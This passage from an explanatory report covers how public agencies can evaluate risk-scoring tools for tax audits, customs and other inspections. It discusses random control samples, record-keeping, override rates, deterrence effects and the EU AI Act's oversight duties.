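Adaptive sampling found about 5% less tax than choosing only the highest predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. Its estimate was almost exactly right on average over the 20 repeats, but a single estimate could be far off. Combining the average error with its standard deviation gives a typical error of about 31% for adaptive sampling, 19% for the highest predictions and 10% for the model's estimate with 10% random audits. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive sampling because public agencies often need an unbiased estimate. An agency that mainly wants to keep its tool accurate might reasonably choose the simpler 10% random sample.

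The simulation used research audits, which examine nearly the whole return, while ordinary IRS audits cover only selected issues. An agency that combined the two kinds of audit would need to search every audited return the same way, or the estimate would again depend on how officers searched.

#### Customs inspections

Two studies of customs fraud used records from African countries that inspected almost all imports, so the researchers knew the inspection results for imports a tool would have skipped. They simulated a tool that selects a small share of imports each week and learns only from the results of those inspections.

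In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) compared inspecting only the highest-scoring items with choosing 10% of items at random and the rest by score. They measured revenue as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have raised. With the random inspections, this share rose from 16% to 57% in the country they call T, but only from 60% to 62% in country M and from 83% to 84% in country N.

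Trade in country T changed a lot: for one type of goods, a different country became the main source within two years. The tool that selected only its top-ranked items learned little about the new trade. More complex ways of choosing the exploratory items raised the share in country T only to 58%, so random selection gave most of the benefit. Random checks also give an agency a control group, which items chosen because the model is uncertain about them cannot do, since they are not representative.

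Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, tested different shares of random inspections with another fraud model. The best share was 20% in country C, 10% in country T, and zero in countries M and N. They also developed a method that adjusts the share over time. The method measures how much new imports differ from those of the last four weeks, uses that difference to set a range of possible shares, and then favours the shares that have produced the most fraud findings.

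In country T, the method did far better than using no random inspections, especially on imports from new importers, where it secured 13% of the possible revenue instead of 1%. In country M, where exploration was unnecessary, it reduced fraud findings by about a tenth. The agency can't know in advance which kind of country it resembles, so permanently keeping a small share of inspections random seems a sensible precaution. Both studies treat the inspection result as the truth, so they can't show whether exploration helps to find fraud that inspectors miss.

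### What to record

An agency can't reconstruct most of the necessary information later, so it has to start recording it when the tool goes live.

| Record for each case | What it allows the evaluator to do |
|---|---|
| The exact score, the tool's version and whether the officer saw the score | Compare decisions with and without the score |
| The reason for selection and the chance of selection | Identify control cases and weight the results |
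| The officer's decision and reason | Find overrides and information missing from the data |
| The officer's identity, as a code | Separate officers' skill and strictness from the tool's ranking |
| Search time | Detect unequal effort |
| The finding, its size and the evidence | Re-check findings and separate trivial errors from serious ones |
| The appeal result and its date | Remove findings that did not stand up |

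The agency should also save the inputs as they stood when the tool calculated the score. If the agency retrains the tool on the current file, a note the officer wrote during the investigation may become an input. The tool will then seem to predict fraud that the officer had already found.

Recent findings tend to look more reliable than old ones because there has been less time for appeals to overturn them. An evaluator should compare findings of the same age, for example by counting only appeals decided within a year of the finding.

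### Reading override rates

An override is a decision against the tool's recommendation. A low override rate, like a high agreement rate, does not prove automation bias. The agency needs second checks on a random sample of overridden cases to interpret the override rate.

Suppose officers dismiss 200 of 1,000 flagged cases, and 30% of the cases they pursue involve offences. If a second officer checks 50 of the dismissed cases and finds offences in 5 (10%), the overrides are probably improving the selection. If the second officer finds offences in 15 (30%), the overrides would be doing no better than dismissing cases at random.

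Official override rates also miss some overrides. An officer may accept a flagged case, close it after five minutes and record no offence. If many of these short checks involve cases with high scores, the true override rate is higher than the official one.

When a tool flags every case above a fixed score, analysts can estimate the flag's effect from the records, without a trial. If the threshold is 70, cases that score 69 and 71 are nearly the same. If officers spend 35 minutes on cases just below the threshold and 50 minutes on those just above it, the flag probably accounts for the extra 15 minutes. This method works only if officers check enough cases on both sides of the threshold and see the flag but not the score. The result may not hold for cases far from the threshold.

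### Hit rates before and after

Agencies often introduce a tool along with other reforms. Liu and colleagues give the example of risk scores in American courts, where the scores' effect on jail populations is hard to separate from the effect of wider changes in how prosecutors work. Similarly, hit rates in Chicago rose after the launch even for inspections that the model did not schedule.

A permanent control group, like the one DWP has for its advances model, makes changes in the hit rate easier to interpret. In this example, the tool flags 10% of cases and officers record no false findings.

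| What changed | Hit rate, flagged | Hit rate, control | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18% | 6% | 3 |
| Offences fall by a third everywhere | 12% | 4% | 3 |
| Officers' detection rate falls by a third | 12% | 4% | 3 |
| The tool ranks cases less well | 12% | 6% | 2 |
| Offences halve, but only in the kinds of case the tool flags | 9% | 5.1% | 1.8 |

An agency that looked only at flagged cases would see the hit rate fall in every row after the first and might conclude each time that the tool had got worse. With controls, it can tell that the falls in the second and third rows had another cause. It still needs second checks to tell a fall in offences from a fall in detection.

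### When a falling hit rate means deterrence

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. If people learn which kinds of case attract checks, some will stop offending, and the tool's lift will fall because it has deterred them. Others may keep offending but disguise their cases. Kim and colleagues warn that importers might analyse the tool's choices to work out how to avoid it. If offenders disguise their cases, the flagged hit rate falls but the control hit rate does not, provided officers can still detect the disguised offences.

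Retraining can undo deterrence. A tool retrained on the lower hit rate will give lower scores to the businesses it has deterred, so the agency will check them less, and some will start to offend again. Random checks would show the offence rate in this group rising, but only if the agency does enough of them to measure the group separately.

To measure deterrence directly, an agency could use the tool in some randomly chosen areas and its old selection method in others. After a year or two, it would compare offence rates in the two groups using random checks that follow the same protocol. The checks would need to sample from all businesses, including those that officers never visited, because deterrence works partly through what people hear from others.

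However, Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that an audit that finds nothing wrong can reduce a taxpayer's later compliance, although their own simulation leaves out any effect of audits on behaviour. If the reduction is large, a tool with many false alarms does harm that its hit rate only partly reflects.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output and to disregard or override it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign trained and competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The six-month minimum is too short for many evaluations, since appeals and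 long audits can take more than a year.

Article 15 requires the developer of a high-risk system that continues to learn once it is in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. It is less clear how this applies to a tool that an agency retrains once a year and releases as a new version.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers only some of the tools an enforcement agency might have.

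- **Benefits:** The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model like Rotterdam's would probably count, although an agency might argue that it only selects people for review.
- **Police:** The list includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending, evaluate evidence or profile people during an investigation. The Act bans predictions of a person's criminal risk based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that forecasts crime only by place seems to fall outside both provisions.
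- **Tax and customs:** The Act's preamble says that systems meant for administrative proceedings by these authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.
- **Business inspections:** The list has no general entry for tools that rank restaurants or other businesses for inspection.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the uses listed above now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

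No article of the Act expressly requires a developer or an agency to measure automation bias. A developer could try to satisfy Article 14 with an on-screen warning and a training course, without finding out whether officers still follow wrong scores. The Act does require developers to assess risks, test their systems and monitor how they perform in use, and a regulator could argue that these duties cover officers' reliance on the output. But the Act sets no method for measuring reliance and no limit on how much is acceptable.

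American law is more specific about measuring errors in payments. Henderson and colleagues explain that many federal agencies must estimate their improper payments. Guidance from 2018 called for a statistically valid estimate with a margin of error of three percentage points or less, and a 2021 revision gave agencies more discretion. The guidance does not cover how officers respond to a score.
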